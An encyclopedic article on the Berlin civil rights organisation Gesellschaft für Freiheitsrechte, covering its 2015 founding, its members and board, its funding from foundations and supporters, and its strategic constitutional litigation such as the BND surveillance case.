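# Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF): founding, structure, funding and strategic litigation

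## Founding and first cases, 2013 to 2017

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights, GFF) is a non-profit association in Berlin that goes to court to defend fundamental rights. It looks for cases that could settle a legal question for many people, finds someone suitable to bring them, coordinates the lawyers and helps pay the legal costs. Eleven people founded it on 14 September 2015, and it went public with its first case fourteen months later. GFF calls itself "the legal protection insurance for the German constitution", a reference to insurance that covers the policyholder's legal fees.

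### The road to Karlsruhe

The first articles of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, list the fundamental rights. GFF's early work repeatedly involved three of them: equality before the law (Article 3), freedom of expression and of the press (Article 5), and the secrecy of post and telecommunications (Article 10). Anyone who claims that the state has violated their fundamental rights can file a constitutional complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, which can declare laws and official acts unconstitutional.

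According to a leaflet on the procedure that RAZ e.V. hosts, the court can void a statute, or overturn a judgment and send the case back. It can't award damages. A complainant has in principle no right to demand any particular action from the legislature, so the legislature generally decides how to replace a voided law.

Complainants usually have to go through the lower courts first and can then challenge the final decision. Sometimes they can challenge a statute directly, and this route matters most for surveillance law. In an interview with Eickstädt and Kurz (2026), *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*, the GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz explained that people whom the state watches in secret may never find out, so it would be unreasonable to make them wait until it happens. Complainants still have to show that the measure is more likely than usual to affect them.

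Anybody can file a constitutional complaint, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht accepts only a small fraction for decision. It received 4,722 in 2025. In 2012, according to the court's *Statistik BVerfG*, its small panels refused to admit 5,173 complaints and granted 143, or about one for every 36 they turned away. Those figures presumably include many hopeless complaints, but even someone with a good case needs a lawyer who knows the court, and a lot of patience. GFF estimates that its proceedings can last up to ten years, and that losing a case can cost from several thousand to several tens of thousands of euros.

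Strategic litigation means bringing or supporting a case to settle a legal question for many people, not only for the person who sues. The famous model is the American campaign by the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation, which backed repeated lawsuits against segregated schools until the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional in 1954. *Strategische Prozessführung* (Boulanger and Krebs 2019) mentions two German forerunners: the mass of constitutional complaints against the 1983 census, and a 1988 suit in which environmental groups went to the Hamburg administrative court on behalf of the North Sea's seals to stop ships from dumping dilute acid.

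### After Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US National Security Agency contractor, revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting digital communications on an enormous scale. The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, was often involved. According to heise online's *10 years of Society for Civil Rights*, the disclosures triggered GFF's work but had no concrete consequences at first.

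This frustrated many people in Berlin. In July 2015, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former federal justice minister, complained that Germany still had no "no-spy" agreement and that the inquiry was moving slowly. She saw this as a sign of how little the Chancellery cared, according to *Verteidigen wir die Freiheit gemeinsam* (2015), published by her own party, the FDP, which was out of government at the time. Ulf Buermeyer, who became GFF's first chair, recalls similar frustration. In a tenth-anniversary piece (GFF, 2025), he has an imagined conversation with his younger self, who complains that the Bundestag has done virtually nothing since Snowden except pass new surveillance laws.

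The younger Buermeyer also says that, outside the environmental sector, no civil society initiative in Germany uses strategic litigation systematically, least of all for fundamental and human rights. This is somewhat overstated. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights had been bringing human rights cases from Berlin since 2007. Reporters Without Borders sued the BND in 2015 over illegal data processing and, according to its *Konsolidierte Fassung des BVerfSchG, des BNDG sowie G10*, won before the Federal Administrative Court. Individual lawyers, including Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, had also filed successful constitutional complaints of their own.

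What Germany did lack was something narrower: a permanent organisation for fundamental rights cases at home, one that would still have its lawyers, contacts and money in place when the next law came along. That is roughly how Spitz (2016), in *GFF launches its strategic litigation for civil rights*, put it, giving the mission as a "sustainable structure" for such cases. GFF wasn't alone in having the idea. Boulanger and Krebs count it among a considerable number of new organisations that openly litigate in this way, though they add that nobody had yet shown empirically that the practice itself had grown. (Buermeyer and another founder, Nora Markard, both spoke at the workshop behind their journal issue, so this literature isn't entirely at arm's length from GFF.)

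### The founders

Buermeyer, who led the small group of volunteers, already had experience at the Federal Constitutional Court. According to his *CV*, he clerked there in 2007 and 2008 and then became a judge at Berlin's regional court. In August 2013, weeks after the first Snowden stories, he left for a one-year law degree at Columbia University in New York. He finished a doctorate on privacy and freedom of information in February 2015. On 7 July 2015, ten weeks before GFF was founded, he appeared before the court in Karlsruhe for Amnesty International Germany and netzpolitik.org, a news site on digital rights, in a case about the investigative powers of the federal criminal police. He was still trying capital crimes in Berlin when he became GFF's chair.

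Malte Spitz, a writer and data protection consultant, spent seven years on the executive committee of the German Greens and joined another of the party's leadership bodies in 2013, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Malte Spitz*. GFF's *Jahresbericht 2025* records that he has led the organisation since its founding. As Secretary General he heads the paid staff, though GFF had none until 2017. GFF insists that it is strictly non-partisan and says that its members include supporters of the Social Democrats, the liberal FDP, the Greens and the Left.

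Markard is a law professor who specializes in public international law and the international protection of human rights. Boris Burghardt is also a lawyer, and Andre Meister was an editor at netzpolitik.org. The other founding members were Tobias Singelnstein, Florian von Alemann, Christine Ambrosi, Peter Schantz, Verena Boos and Tim Wihl. GFF's *Satzung der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte e.V* (2019) reproduces the founding document with all eleven names at the end.

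Volker Tripp sat on the early executive board, the unpaid body that runs the association, but was not one of the eleven founders. When he left for personal reasons, the general assembly of 3 July 2017 elected Burghardt, a founder, to the board and confirmed Buermeyer and Markard in their seats.

### From a signature to an office

The founders adopted the bylaws on 14 September 2015. The bylaws describe entry in the register of associations as a future step, so registration came later. The tax authorities granted charitable status in 2016. Otherwise very little happened in public for over a year, while the founders asked foundations and friendly organisations for money to pay for the first cases.

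GFF's 2017 annual report, *Jahresbericht der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte 2017*, lists small contributions from several organisations. The Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known hacker association, donated €15,000 and netzpolitik.org €10,000. The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, gave $25,000 between 2015 and 2017 for two constitutional complaints. The foundation Stiftung bridge gave €14,000 for a campaign and for work on freedom of information.

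GFF launched on 10 November 2016 with an interview in the weekly *Die Zeit*, in which Buermeyer and Spitz said they were entering new territory. Five days later, they presented its first case at a press conference in Berlin.

Two larger grants then paid for an office and staff. From July 2017 the Bewegungsstiftung, a foundation that supports social movements, provided €50,000 over two years, and the Open Society Foundations added $80,000 in general funding for 2017 and 2018. GFF rented rooms at Hessische Straße 10, where about 80 people came to the opening on 28 August 2017. Spitz became a part-time employee, Katharina Mikulčak took over communications in September and a student assistant started in November, but none of them was a staff litigator.

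GFF's income rose from about €91,000 in 2016 to about €205,000 in 2017, of which it spent only about €31,000 on staff. By the end of 2017 it had around 800 supporting members, who pay a regular contribution but have no vote. The minimum contribution was €90 a year, or €36 for people in education.

GFF agreed to divide data protection work with NOYB, the organisation that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems was setting up at the same time. GFF would deal with intrusions by the state, and NOYB with those by companies such as Facebook.

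### The caseload of 2017

By the end of 2017 GFF had six cases or groups of cases. In all of them it coordinated, publicised and helped to fund the litigation, while outside lawyers and law professors wrote the briefs and represented the people who sued. Four of the six were constitutional complaints, all directly challenging a statute.

The first case concerned the Article 10 Act, which lets the BND search international telecommunications to and from Germany without suspecting anyone in particular. Lawyers had often challenged individual measures under the Act, but GFF challenged the provisions themselves, arguing that they set the threshold for surveillance far too low and burdened foreigners more heavily than Germans. Bäcker filed the complaint, *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2016), for Amnesty International's German section and five individuals, three in Germany and two in the United States.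 Amnesty helped choose the individuals from its own staff and activists. They regularly phone and write across the border, so the BND could intercept their communications even if they had done nothing wrong. Amnesty and the Open Society Foundations paid for the case. The complainants won a partial victory eight years later, in November 2024 (GFF, *Article 10 Act*). A related complaint about the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad went to the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe in December 2017 and became far better known.

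GFF's second challenge was to Bavaria's law on its domestic intelligence service, a new version of which took effect on 1 August 2016. It allowed the service to use telecommunications data that companies had to store, which no other German intelligence service was allowed to do. The service could also bug homes and search computers remotely, with what GFF considered almost no conditions. In this case, people likely to be under surveillance were easy to find, because the service publishes an annual report naming the organisations it regards as a concern. The complainants were activists and officers of groups in that report, mainly the Bavarian branch of an association of people persecuted under the Nazis. Another foundation, Stiftung Erneuerbare Freiheit, funded the case.

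A complaint filed in January 2017 challenged section 202d of the Criminal Code, which makes it an offence to fence stolen data (*Datenhehlerei*). Parliament had meant the section mainly for people who trade in stolen credit card numbers and user accounts, but the wording also covered files that a source leaks to a reporter. The section contains an exception for journalists, but GFF argued that it was too narrow because it left out part-time bloggers and the lawyers and computer experts who help newsrooms understand a leak. The complainants included netzpolitik.org, Reporters Without Borders, and the reporters Peter Hornung, who had worked on the Panama Papers, and Hajo Seppelt, known for investigating doping at the Olympics. Two legal academics and a defence lawyer from Cologne wrote the brief, with research from students at a law clinic of Berlin's Humboldt University. Netzpolitik.org and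 Reporters Without Borders shared the cost.

Netzpolitik.org, which had given GFF start-up money, was now a complainant and was also helping to pay for the complaint. Buermeyer and Netzpolitik.org's editor Meister were both GFF founders and complainants. The overlap was not improper, because complainants must be affected by the law they challenge, and these people were. But the early cases clearly grew out of the founders' own circles. Spitz had said at the launch that GFF would begin in the fields where its founders were "most active".

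For freedom of information suits, GFF instead made a standing offer of "transparency sponsorships". Germany has had a federal law since 2005 that entitles citizens to information from the authorities, and GFF thought that officials were refusing too many requests without good reason. Where a refused request was of obvious public interest, GFF found a lawyer and covered the court and legal fees in the first instance. The plaintiffs were the people whose requests had been refused, and GFF preferred journalists. GFF worked with FragDenStaat, an online platform for such requests, and Stiftung bridge and the Rudolf Augstein Stiftung provided the money.

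Unlike GFF's other first cases, the equal pay case did not concern surveillance or secrecy, and it predated GFF. An award-winning investigative journalist had sued the public broadcaster ZDF in the spring of 2015, after discovering that male colleagues had for years earned more than she did for the same or comparable work. She wanted first to know exactly what they earned, and then to receive the same pay, backdated, and compensation for the discrimination. The Berlin labour court dismissed her claim in early February 2017, and she appealed. The law firm Röttgen, Kluge & Hund represented her, while GFF advised on strategy and explained the case to lawyers and the public. GFF named no outside funder for the case. It had already planned for another loss: a constitutional complaint was possible, and the questions of European law could go to the European Court of Justice.

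## How GFF chooses and builds a case, 2017 to 2022

By October 2020 GFF had taken more than 40 cases to court, according to GFF's *Jahresbericht der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte 2018/2019*, up from six cases or groups of cases at the end of 2017. It had moved beyond constitutional complaints. With Reporters Without Borders, the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights and netzpolitik.org, it filed a criminal complaint against the managers of FinFisher, a Munich group of companies that GFF suspected of selling spyware to the Turkish government without an export licence. It also helped Hermann Theisen, a peace activist, win three acquittals on appeal after lower courts had convicted him of urging employees of arms and pharmaceutical companies to blow the whistle. GFF builds its cases in much the same way, though their subjects vary a lot.

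### From a legal question to a changed law

GFF starts from a general legal question, such as whether the BND has to respect the rights of foreigners abroad. It then needs a complainant whose own situation raises that question, and usually a partner organisation that knows the field and can find such a person. Lawyers or law professors write the brief, and GFF publicises the case to encourage public debate about the underlying issue. If the complainant wins, the legislature, an agency or an employer has to change a law or practice, and the ruling should also affect people outside the case. A decision of the Federal Constitutional Court, for example, binds every German court and authority.

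A direct complaint against a statute is most likely to fail early, before the judges decide whether the statute is constitutional. They may find that the law doesn't affect the complainants enough, that the brief leaves out something important, or that another court should have considered the matter first. Complainants must also file within a year of the law taking effect.

Cases that go through the lower courts have a safer start, because somebody has already been convicted, underpaid or refused a document. But that person has to persist for years, and the other side can prevent a ruling by giving in. If an authority hands over the document at the last minute, for example, the plaintiff is satisfied but the law doesn't change. Legislatures can also end a case by amending the law. North Rhine-Westphalia changed its police law in early 2026, which made a GFF complaint from 2022 moot, as Görlitz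 explained in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?*.

A win in court may not last, either. Brunner, Jain and Theinert, in *Strategische Prozessführung für mehr Bodengerechtigkeit?*, describe what followed the Federal Constitutional Court's 2021 climate order, in a case GFF did not bring. Ministers had to respond to the order and the public judged them against it, but in April 2024 the Bundestag passed a new version of the climate act that the three authors consider a step backwards. They also warn that a defeat can make the law worse for everyone, not only the person who sued.

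### Which cases, and against whom

GFF writes in its FAQ that "the long-term goal determines the selection of suitable cases". The goal also determines the legal route and each step along it, and several cases may build on one another. GFF can therefore turn down someone with a strong claim if winning it would help nobody else. It says it can't take every case people bring to it.

The FAQ lists four fields: democracy and the people who sustain it, such as journalists and whistleblowers; freedom in the digital age; equal rights; and social participation, which covers housing, health care and an adequate standard of living. Most of GFF's opponents are public authorities. GFF will also act against companies and other private bodies, but only for people or rights with the weaker lobby, such as tenants or press freedom.

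One of GFF's private opponents was a Bavarian club that barred women from its annual fishing competition. GFF supported a woman who wanted to take part. Buermeyer said in an interview with Sibum (2021), *To protect basic rights in their full range*, that she had won in the district court and the club had appealed. The competition itself matters little to most people, but the case raises the broader question of whether a private club may exclude women from a tradition like this one.

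### Who does what

The plaintiff is usually a suitable partner organisation or someone close to it. The partner also tends to know the subject better than GFF does. A journalists' union, for example, knows how reporters protect sources, and hackers know how spyware gets onto a phone. GFF still handles coordination, publicity and money. University law clinics, where students work on real cases, help with research. GFF also writes *amicus curiae* briefs, which are legal opinions from someone who is not a party to the case. These are routine in the United States but still unusual in Germany.

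According to the same FAQ, GFF "does not provide legal advice or representation" and leaves both to cooperating lawyers and professors. That was a fair description in 2017, when GFF had no staff litigators, but its employees now do some of this work. GFF writes on its own page about itself that "our lawyers bring cases before the Federal Constitutional Court". In the BND case, the court lists Matthias Bäcker, a law professor, and Bijan Moini, a lawyer on GFF's staff, as the complainants' representatives. Görlitz, a litigation coordinator at GFF, has also brought several complaints against state police laws with it. GFF still uses outside counsel and, as the FAQ says, is not a law firm that anyone can hire.

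### Getting into court without a surveillance order

The equal pay case reached the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe through the lower courts, whereas GFF filed its complaints about surveillance laws there directly. Direct complaints must meet their own conditions.

Anyone who challenges a statute itself must show that it affects them individually, directly and at present. Directness is hard to show for a law that permits wiretapping, because the law affects people only once an officer uses it. They would normally have to wait for the wiretap and challenge that. The court makes an exception for secret measures, even if the authorities must notify people afterwards, as long as they can delay the notice for a very long time.

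Complainants must still be likely targets, so GFF looks for people who have done nothing wrong but whom an agency would plausibly want to watch, or whose contacts it would want to watch. Someone who had to confess to a crime to prove they were at risk of surveillance would make a poor complainant.

Complainants must also satisfy the requirement of subsidiarity, which means first trying every other remedy that might help, even an uncertain one. The constitutional judges require this because they want the ordinary courts to establish the facts and interpret the ordinary law. They waive it if the case raises only constitutional questions and a lower court's view would add nothing. The BND complaint met this requirement in 2020, but a complaint about software vulnerabilities failed to a year later.

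### The BND case

In December 2016 the Bundestag amended the BND Act in response to its inquiry into the Snowden disclosures. The amendment gave a legal basis to the BND's existing practice of intercepting communications between foreigners abroad without suspecting them of anything. The Chancellery chose the networks. Software then tried to filter out the communications of Germans and people in Germany, and searched the content of the rest for "selectors", about 90% of which were identifiers such as email addresses. An average of 260 communications a day reached the BND's specialist departments. These figures come from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020), which relied mostly on the government's statements for them.

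The government and the BND held that press freedom and the secrecy of telecommunications did not protect foreigners abroad at all. GFF refers to this view by its nickname, the "space theory", in its 2017 annual report. The Federal Constitutional Court had left the point open in 1999, so GFF had an important question that no court had settled.

The BND case also had unusually good complainants. GFF's *BND Act on worldwide mass surveillance* names four investigative journalists among them: Richard Norton-Taylor (Britain), Blaž Zgaga (Slovenia), Raúl Olmos (Mexico) and Khadija Ismayilova (Azerbaijan). Their work made their communications likely to interest the BND. They could invoke press freedom as well as telecommunications secrecy, and tell the public a concrete story about sources who stop calling. GFF added that the BND might pass what it found to foreign services, an alarming prospect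 for a reporter in an autocracy.

The other complainants added further legal questions to the case. Reporters Sans Frontières, the French organisation, raised the question of whether a legal entity from another EU country could rely on the Basic Law. The organisation and three of the individuals argued that EU citizens should have the same protection as Germans. Michael Mörth, a German human rights lawyer in Guatemala, worked for a foreign organisation, and the judges had to decide whether he therefore lost the protection he would otherwise have had.

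Five German press organisations supported the complaint: two journalists' unions, the networks n-ost and netzwerk recherche, and the German section of Reporters Without Borders. They and the Open Society Foundations paid for it. GFF filed in December 2017, days or weeks before the one-year limit ran out. It presented the case in January 2018 at the Berlin studio of the broadcaster ARD, with a campaign called "No Trust No News".

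Little then happened in public for almost two years. In December 2019 the court announced a two-day hearing for 14 and 15 January 2020. The judges sent out a list of technical questions beforehand. At the hearing they heard from the BND and its overseers, an internet industry association, a telecoms company and a barrister who advised Britain's surveillance watchdog. They also heard from the Chaos Computer Club, one of GFF's first donors.

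The judges dismissed the government's argument that the complaint was inadmissible. The complainants could not know whether the BND was reading their messages, and sending the case to the administrative courts would have been pointless because the Federal Administrative Court had rejected earlier suits by plaintiffs who could not identify a specific act of surveillance.

On the main question, the judges relied on Article 1(3) of the Basic Law, which binds the legislature, the executive and the judiciary to fundamental rights and contains no territorial limit. Its drafters did not discuss surveillance abroad, but they were reacting to Nazi rule and wanted fundamental rights to bind the state comprehensively. The judges also linked these rights to universal human rights, which apply across borders.

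The judges said that German fundamental rights abroad restrain only German authorities, in answer to the objection that Germany would be exporting its constitution. The rights impose nothing on other countries and give the BND no new powers there. The judges left room for the protection to be weaker or different abroad.

Under this reasoning, the statute failed for two reasons. The Basic Law requires a statute that restricts a fundamental right to name that right, and the Bundestag had deliberately named none because it thought none applied. The statute also lacked safeguards: precise purposes, protection for confidential relationships such as those between journalists and sources, strict conditions for passing data on, and independent oversight, including a court-like body that could make final decisions.

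GFF overstates the ruling in its headline that the court declared the BND's "practice of worldwide mass surveillance" unconstitutional. The Federal Constitutional Court held that surveillance of this kind is compatible with the Basic Law in principle, as an exceptional power within tight limits. It also let the defective provisions stay in force until the end of 2021 at the latest, so the BND could continue this surveillance while the Bundestag wrote a new law, which GFF also challenged. The complainants won outright on the principle that German fundamental rights protect foreigners abroad from surveillance by the German state, the point the government had most firmly denied.

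### Air passengers: many suits, one question

Since May 2018 airlines have had to send data on their passengers, including addresses, phone numbers and travelling companions, to the Federal Criminal Police Office. The office checks the data against police databases, analyses them with algorithms and keeps them for five years. Wahl reports that the system had produced 94,098 automatic hits by the end of March 2019, and that officers who checked them by hand took action in only 277 cases, about one in 340.

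The German law implements an EU directive, so GFF wanted a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Passengers can hardly bring a case there themselves because, as Cebulak, Morvillo and Salomon explain in *Strategic Litigation in EU Law* (2024), people who challenge general EU legislation must show that it singles them out from everyone else, and a rule about all air passengers doesn't do that. They can instead sue in a national court and persuade the judge to refer the question to Luxembourg.

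GFF organised a series of suits because a single judge might refuse. In May 2019 it announced actions in the administrative court in Wiesbaden and in several civil courts (Wahl, *Collection of PNR Data Under Judicial Scrutiny in Germany*, 2019). The plaintiffs came from across Europe. An outside firm, Geulen & Klinger, represented those in Wiesbaden, including Emilio De Capitani, who lived in Belgium (*Complaint and Application for a Temporary Injunction*, English version, Statewatch, 2019).

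The plan worked quickly. A Cologne court referred the question to the CJEU on 20 January 2020 (EDRi, *CJEU to decide on processing of passenger data under PNR Directive*, 2020). A Wiesbaden court followed with two references, one about flights leaving the EU and one about flights within it (Wahl, *German Court Asks CJEU about Compatibility of PNR Legislation*, 2020).

The Court of Justice ruled on 21 June 2022, but in a case brought by a Belgian organisation, the Ligue des droits humains. It upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly, so that governments may process passenger data only as far as strictly necessary. According to a note by the Bundestag's research service, courts in all member states must follow that interpretation in other disputes too. GFF therefore got the Europe-wide ruling it had wanted, though it did not win it alone. The ruling did not achieve GFF's larger aim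 of ending the mass processing of passenger data.

### Software vulnerabilities: a lost complaint with a useful judgment

Baden-Württemberg's police may secretly install software on a device to read messages before they are encrypted. They can do this through a "zero-day" vulnerability, a flaw the developer doesn't know about. GFF coordinated a complaint arguing that this power gives the police a reason to keep such flaws secret, which leaves everyone who uses the same software exposed to criminals. The complainants wanted a ban on exploiting unknown flaws or, failing that, a procedure for deciding which ones to report.

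The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 8 June 2021* (2021) dismissed the complaint as inadmissible, but not because of who brought it. The judges accepted that anyone who uses a computer with unknown flaws is affected, even if millions of others are too.

The complainants in the BND case wanted the state to stop doing something, but these complainants said it was doing too little to protect them. That made their case harder, because the legislature has a lot of freedom in how it protects people. The court steps in only if the legislature has done nothing, or if its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall well short. Complainants must therefore go through the existing safeguards and explain why they are not enough. These complainants had not dealt properly with several, including data protection assessments and a new state cybersecurity act. The act took effect more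 than two years after they had filed, but the judges expected them to keep their brief up to date. The judges also thought that administrative courts should first work out what these rather new rules required.

Still, the order contains much of what the complainants asked for. The state has a specific duty to protect users when an authority learns of a zero-day flaw, though there is no right to an outright ban. The law must require the authority to weigh the danger of leaving the flaw open against the flaw's value for surveillance, and to report the flaw to the developer unless that value is greater.

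The internet industry association eco called the ruling "an important success for IT security" even though the court dismissed the complaint. Legally, that seems fair, since the court put the duty in its headnotes, which the complainants and others can cite in later cases. But the court did not find that Baden-Württemberg had breached the duty. It set no deadline for a new law, and the state's police law did not change.

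### Whose cases are they?

One objection to this planning is that organisations, not the people affected, decide what goes to court. Brunner and colleagues write that strategic litigation to some extent uses a person's legal position to pursue larger political goals, and that the person's interests can conflict with those goals. Cebulak and colleagues note that lawyers may choose a cause first and then pick the most suitable petitioner. They also stress the importance of money, expertise and contacts. In British research they cite, groups with a wider campaign often crowdfunded their cases, while individuals fighting over their own entitlements rarely did.

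The usual reply is that without an organisation many of these people would have no case at all. In Hahn, *Strategische Prozessführung im Klagekollektiv*, a study that includes cases on migration and surveillance, the legal scholar Lisa Hahn argues that joining forces can overcome the barriers that keep individuals out of court. (Hahn is sympathetic to the practice, and also co-wrote Dietrich, Franke and colleagues, *Strategische Prozessführung in der Sozialen Arbeit*, a guide for social workers produced in cooperation with GFF.)

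The reply is convincing for the BND case. A Mexican reporter is unlikely to challenge a German intelligence law alone, and the complainants wanted what GFF wanted. They were not asking for money, so they had no private settlement to tempt them. The objection is stronger when someone's livelihood is at stake. GFF also supported a Berlin woman whose former partner had badly injured her. The authorities refused her victims' compensation on the ground that she had chosen to have a relationship with him. If they had offered to pay her in return for dropping the case, she would have had strong reason to accept, and GFF would have lost the chance to set a precedent.

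Even where everyone agrees, GFF chooses the questions. Its early focus on surveillance cases came from what its founders knew and cared about, and people whose problems fit none of its long-term goals have to look elsewhere. Hahn shows that an organisation can give people access to the courts that they could not get alone, but not that it will pick the people who most need help.

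## Who runs GFF and who pays for it, 2018 to 2026

GFF has 36 voting members and thousands of supporting members who have no vote. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), GFF's entry in the parliament's lobby register, lists 33 individuals and three organisations as members on 2 July 2026. A small group therefore controls which questions GFF takes to court, with a budget that grew about ninefold between 2018 and 2025.

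### The board and its voters

The regular members make up the general assembly, formally GFF's highest body. They elect the executive board for two years, approve its conduct afterwards, amend the bylaws and appoint the auditors. Prospective regular members must apply to the executive board, so the board chooses the people who later vote on it. Supporting members, according to GFF, have no influence on its direction or choice of cases. These rules make it hard for outsiders to take over GFF by joining in large numbers, but they also mean that supporters who dislike a decision can do little except stop paying.

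Board members are volunteers, but GFF paid one of them an allowance for the work, according to its 2018/2019 annual report. The assembly changed the bylaws in May 2019 to permit such payments, and GFF set up a committee to advise on them.

According to his CV, Buermeyer was GFF's legal director from October 2020 to May 2023 while remaining on the board, so he helped lead the staff and supervise it at the same time.

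At the end of 2019 the board still consisted of three founders, Buermeyer, Markard and Burghardt. By 2024 John Philipp Thurn and Dana-Sophia Valentiner had joined them. On 7 April 2025 the assembly re-elected everyone except Buermeyer and added two new members, the professor Leonie Steinl and Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament. GFF said goodbye to Buermeyer at its tenth-anniversary party on 19 September 2025. The six elected in April 2025 were still on the board in July 2026. The register lists them all as members, with no chair, and their two-year term runs until spring 2027.

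### Who decides on cases

Spitz, the Secretary General, runs the organisation from day to day. The two legal directors are Bijan Moini, the first fully qualified lawyer GFF hired, and Sarah Lincoln, who took the role in 2025. Moini also led GFF's work on whether the far-right party AfD is unconstitutional. There are three subject teams: equal rights and social participation, headed by Lincoln; democracy, headed by Joschka Selinger; and freedom in the digital age, headed by Jürgen Bering. Smaller teams handle communications, fundraising, policy, IT and administration.

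It is less clear who makes the final decision on a case. According to GFF's English transparency page, only a "Board of Directors" can select, conduct and end cases, in close consultation with the executive board and the legal team. This body can't be the executive board itself, since it consults that board, but the page doesn't name its members. The phrase is most likely a loose translation for the senior management, meaning Spitz and perhaps the legal directors. If so, employees choose the cases, and the elected volunteers advise them and otherwise have only indirect control, through votes on budget and strategy.

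The staff has become too large for volunteers to direct in detail. The office usually had three or four people in early 2018 and more than ten at the end of 2019, though that included trainees and interns, and even Spitz worked only 65% of full-time hours. By December 2025 GFF had 38 regular employees, six student employees, a project assistant, ten legal trainees and two interns. Staff costs rose from about €143,000 in 2018 to €2.6 million in 2025.

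GFF bases its salaries on the federal public service scale. A fundraising job it advertised in autumn 2026 paid €4,300 to €5,050 a month before tax, according to its *Jobs* page.

### Supporters and foundations

GFF had 332 supporting members in 2016 and 4,916 at the end of 2025. The number almost doubled between 2019 and 2021 but rose by only about 31% over the next four years. More than 400 people joined in 2024, but the total rose by just 183, which GFF's *Jahresbericht 2024* attributes to a clean-up of the membership records. The total passed 5,000 in 2026.

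Contributions from these people count together with one-off donations in GFF's accounts. Institutional grants, mostly from foundations, are separate:

| Year | Supporting members | Donations and contributions | Institutional grants | Grants as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,387 | €367,178 | €111,726 | 23% |
| 2019 | 1,917 | €407,926 | €322,762 | 44% |
| 2020 | 2,992 | €541,177 | €490,765 | 48% |
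| 2021 | 3,759 | €594,873 | €883,490 | 60% |
| 2022 | 4,040 | €603,572 | €1,332,757 | 69% |
| 2023 | 4,490 | €705,766 | €1,675,020 | 70% |
| 2024 | 4,673 | €963,913 | €2,084,280 | 68% |
| 2025 | 4,916 | €1,990,826 | €1,985,079 | 50% |

Foundations paid for most of GFF's expansion between 2018 and 2024. Grants were almost €2 million higher in 2024 than in 2018, while donations and contributions were only about €600,000 higher. Supporting members provide the most predictable money, and GFF talks about them more than its other funders, calling them the financial foundation of its cases.

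The early grants mainly helped GFF build an organisation. Luminate, a philanthropic group set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, gave $250,000 for 2018 and 2019. The Open Society Foundations continued their general funding at about $40,000 a year and added $150,000 for work from November 2019 to April 2021 to protect civil society groups' freedom to operate.

Later grants were more often tied to a particular subject. Stiftung Mercator, a large private foundation in Essen, is now GFF's biggest funder. It gave between €630,000 and €640,000 in 2025 for three projects, according to the Bundestag's register. One is the Center for User Rights, which challenges platforms such as Meta and X. Luminate and the Open Society Foundations also support it. Another is Bündnis F5, an alliance of five organisations that lobbies on digital policy. Through the third, Recht effektiv, GFF passes money on to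 groups that help people who can rarely get a lawyer, such as migrants in detention awaiting deportation.

The European Artificial Intelligence Fund paid for work on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Robert Bosch Stiftung supports GFF's work on social rights, and Arcadia, a British charitable fund, paid for a project on copyright. The Alfred Landecker Foundation funded training and advice for police officers who want to report misconduct by colleagues. That project ended in March 2025.

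Grants for specific subjects can influence what GFF works on, even if foundations don't choose its cases. A grant for platform regulation pays for people who work on that subject, and there may be no such grant for, say, prisoners' rights. General funding avoids this problem, but it has become scarcer. In its 2024 report GFF warned that several general grants had run out or soon would, and that some funders were withdrawing from Europe. It tries to cover the gaps with donations. In 2025 the foundation of the campaign group Campact gave GFF money to improve its fundraising, so that it would depend less on foundations.

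### The unusual year 2025

GFF's income in 2025 was €4,369,907, about €1.1 million more than in 2024. Besides donations and grants, this included €12,070 in fees, €7,459 in reimbursed legal costs and court-ordered payments, and €374,473 in other income.

Most of the increase came from one appeal. On 30 January 2025 GFF asked the public to pay for a legal report on whether the Federal Constitutional Court could ban the AfD as unconstitutional. The appeal raised over €400,000 in the first 24 hours and more than €900,000 in total, from about 18,000 people. These donors outnumbered GFF's supporting members by more than three to one, and they gave nearly as much as GFF received in donations and contributions in all of 2024.

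GFF also received a windfall of €300,000 from the phone company Vodafone. Other income more than doubled, mainly because several old cases ended and GFF could release money it had set aside for their costs.

Without the appeal and the Vodafone payment, income in 2025 would have been about €3.2 million, slightly less than in 2024, assuming GFF booked all the money from the appeal in 2025. The equal split between donations and grants in 2025 therefore doesn't show that GFF has found a lasting alternative to foundations.

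GFF spent €3,818,319, of which €2,628,794, or 69%, went on staff. Case, legal and advisory costs came to only €217,294. GFF's own lawyers now do much of the legal work, so it appears under salaries. GFF passed on or donated €345,768 to other organisations, two and a half times as much as the year before. It hired eight employees and a student for the AfD report.

This left a surplus of €551,588. The Vodafone payment was equal to more than half of that amount. GFF added the surplus to its free reserve, which rose to just over €1.1 million. GFF said that the surplus came from one-off events and gave it no structural security.

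Auditors were still checking these figures when GFF published them, so they may change slightly. The 2024 annual report gave a surplus of €297,458, but the audited figure in GFF's *Bericht über die Prüfung des Jahresabschlusses zum 31. Dezember 2024* (2025) was €281,314. The auditors had no objections to the 2024 accounts. GFF isn't legally required to draw up full commercial accounts and commissions the audit voluntarily.

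### What a defeat costs

The reserve matters because in most German courts the loser pays. GFF's opponents usually have far more money, and if GFF's side loses, GFF covers the court costs and both sides' legal costs so that the plaintiff doesn't have to.

GFF doesn't make a profit when it wins either. The other side pays the court costs and part of the lawyers' fees, but GFF has to cover the rest, along with the work of its own staff. It puts whatever it gets back into new cases or its litigation reserve. In 2025, it received €7,459 from reimbursements and court-ordered payments together, equal to about 3% of that year's case and advisory costs.

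A case can last ten years, much longer than the two or three years a grant usually runs. After each judgment, GFF also has to decide quickly whether to go to the next court, which would bring new fees and another risk of losing. If it had no spare money at that point, it might have to abandon a plaintiff before the case is over.

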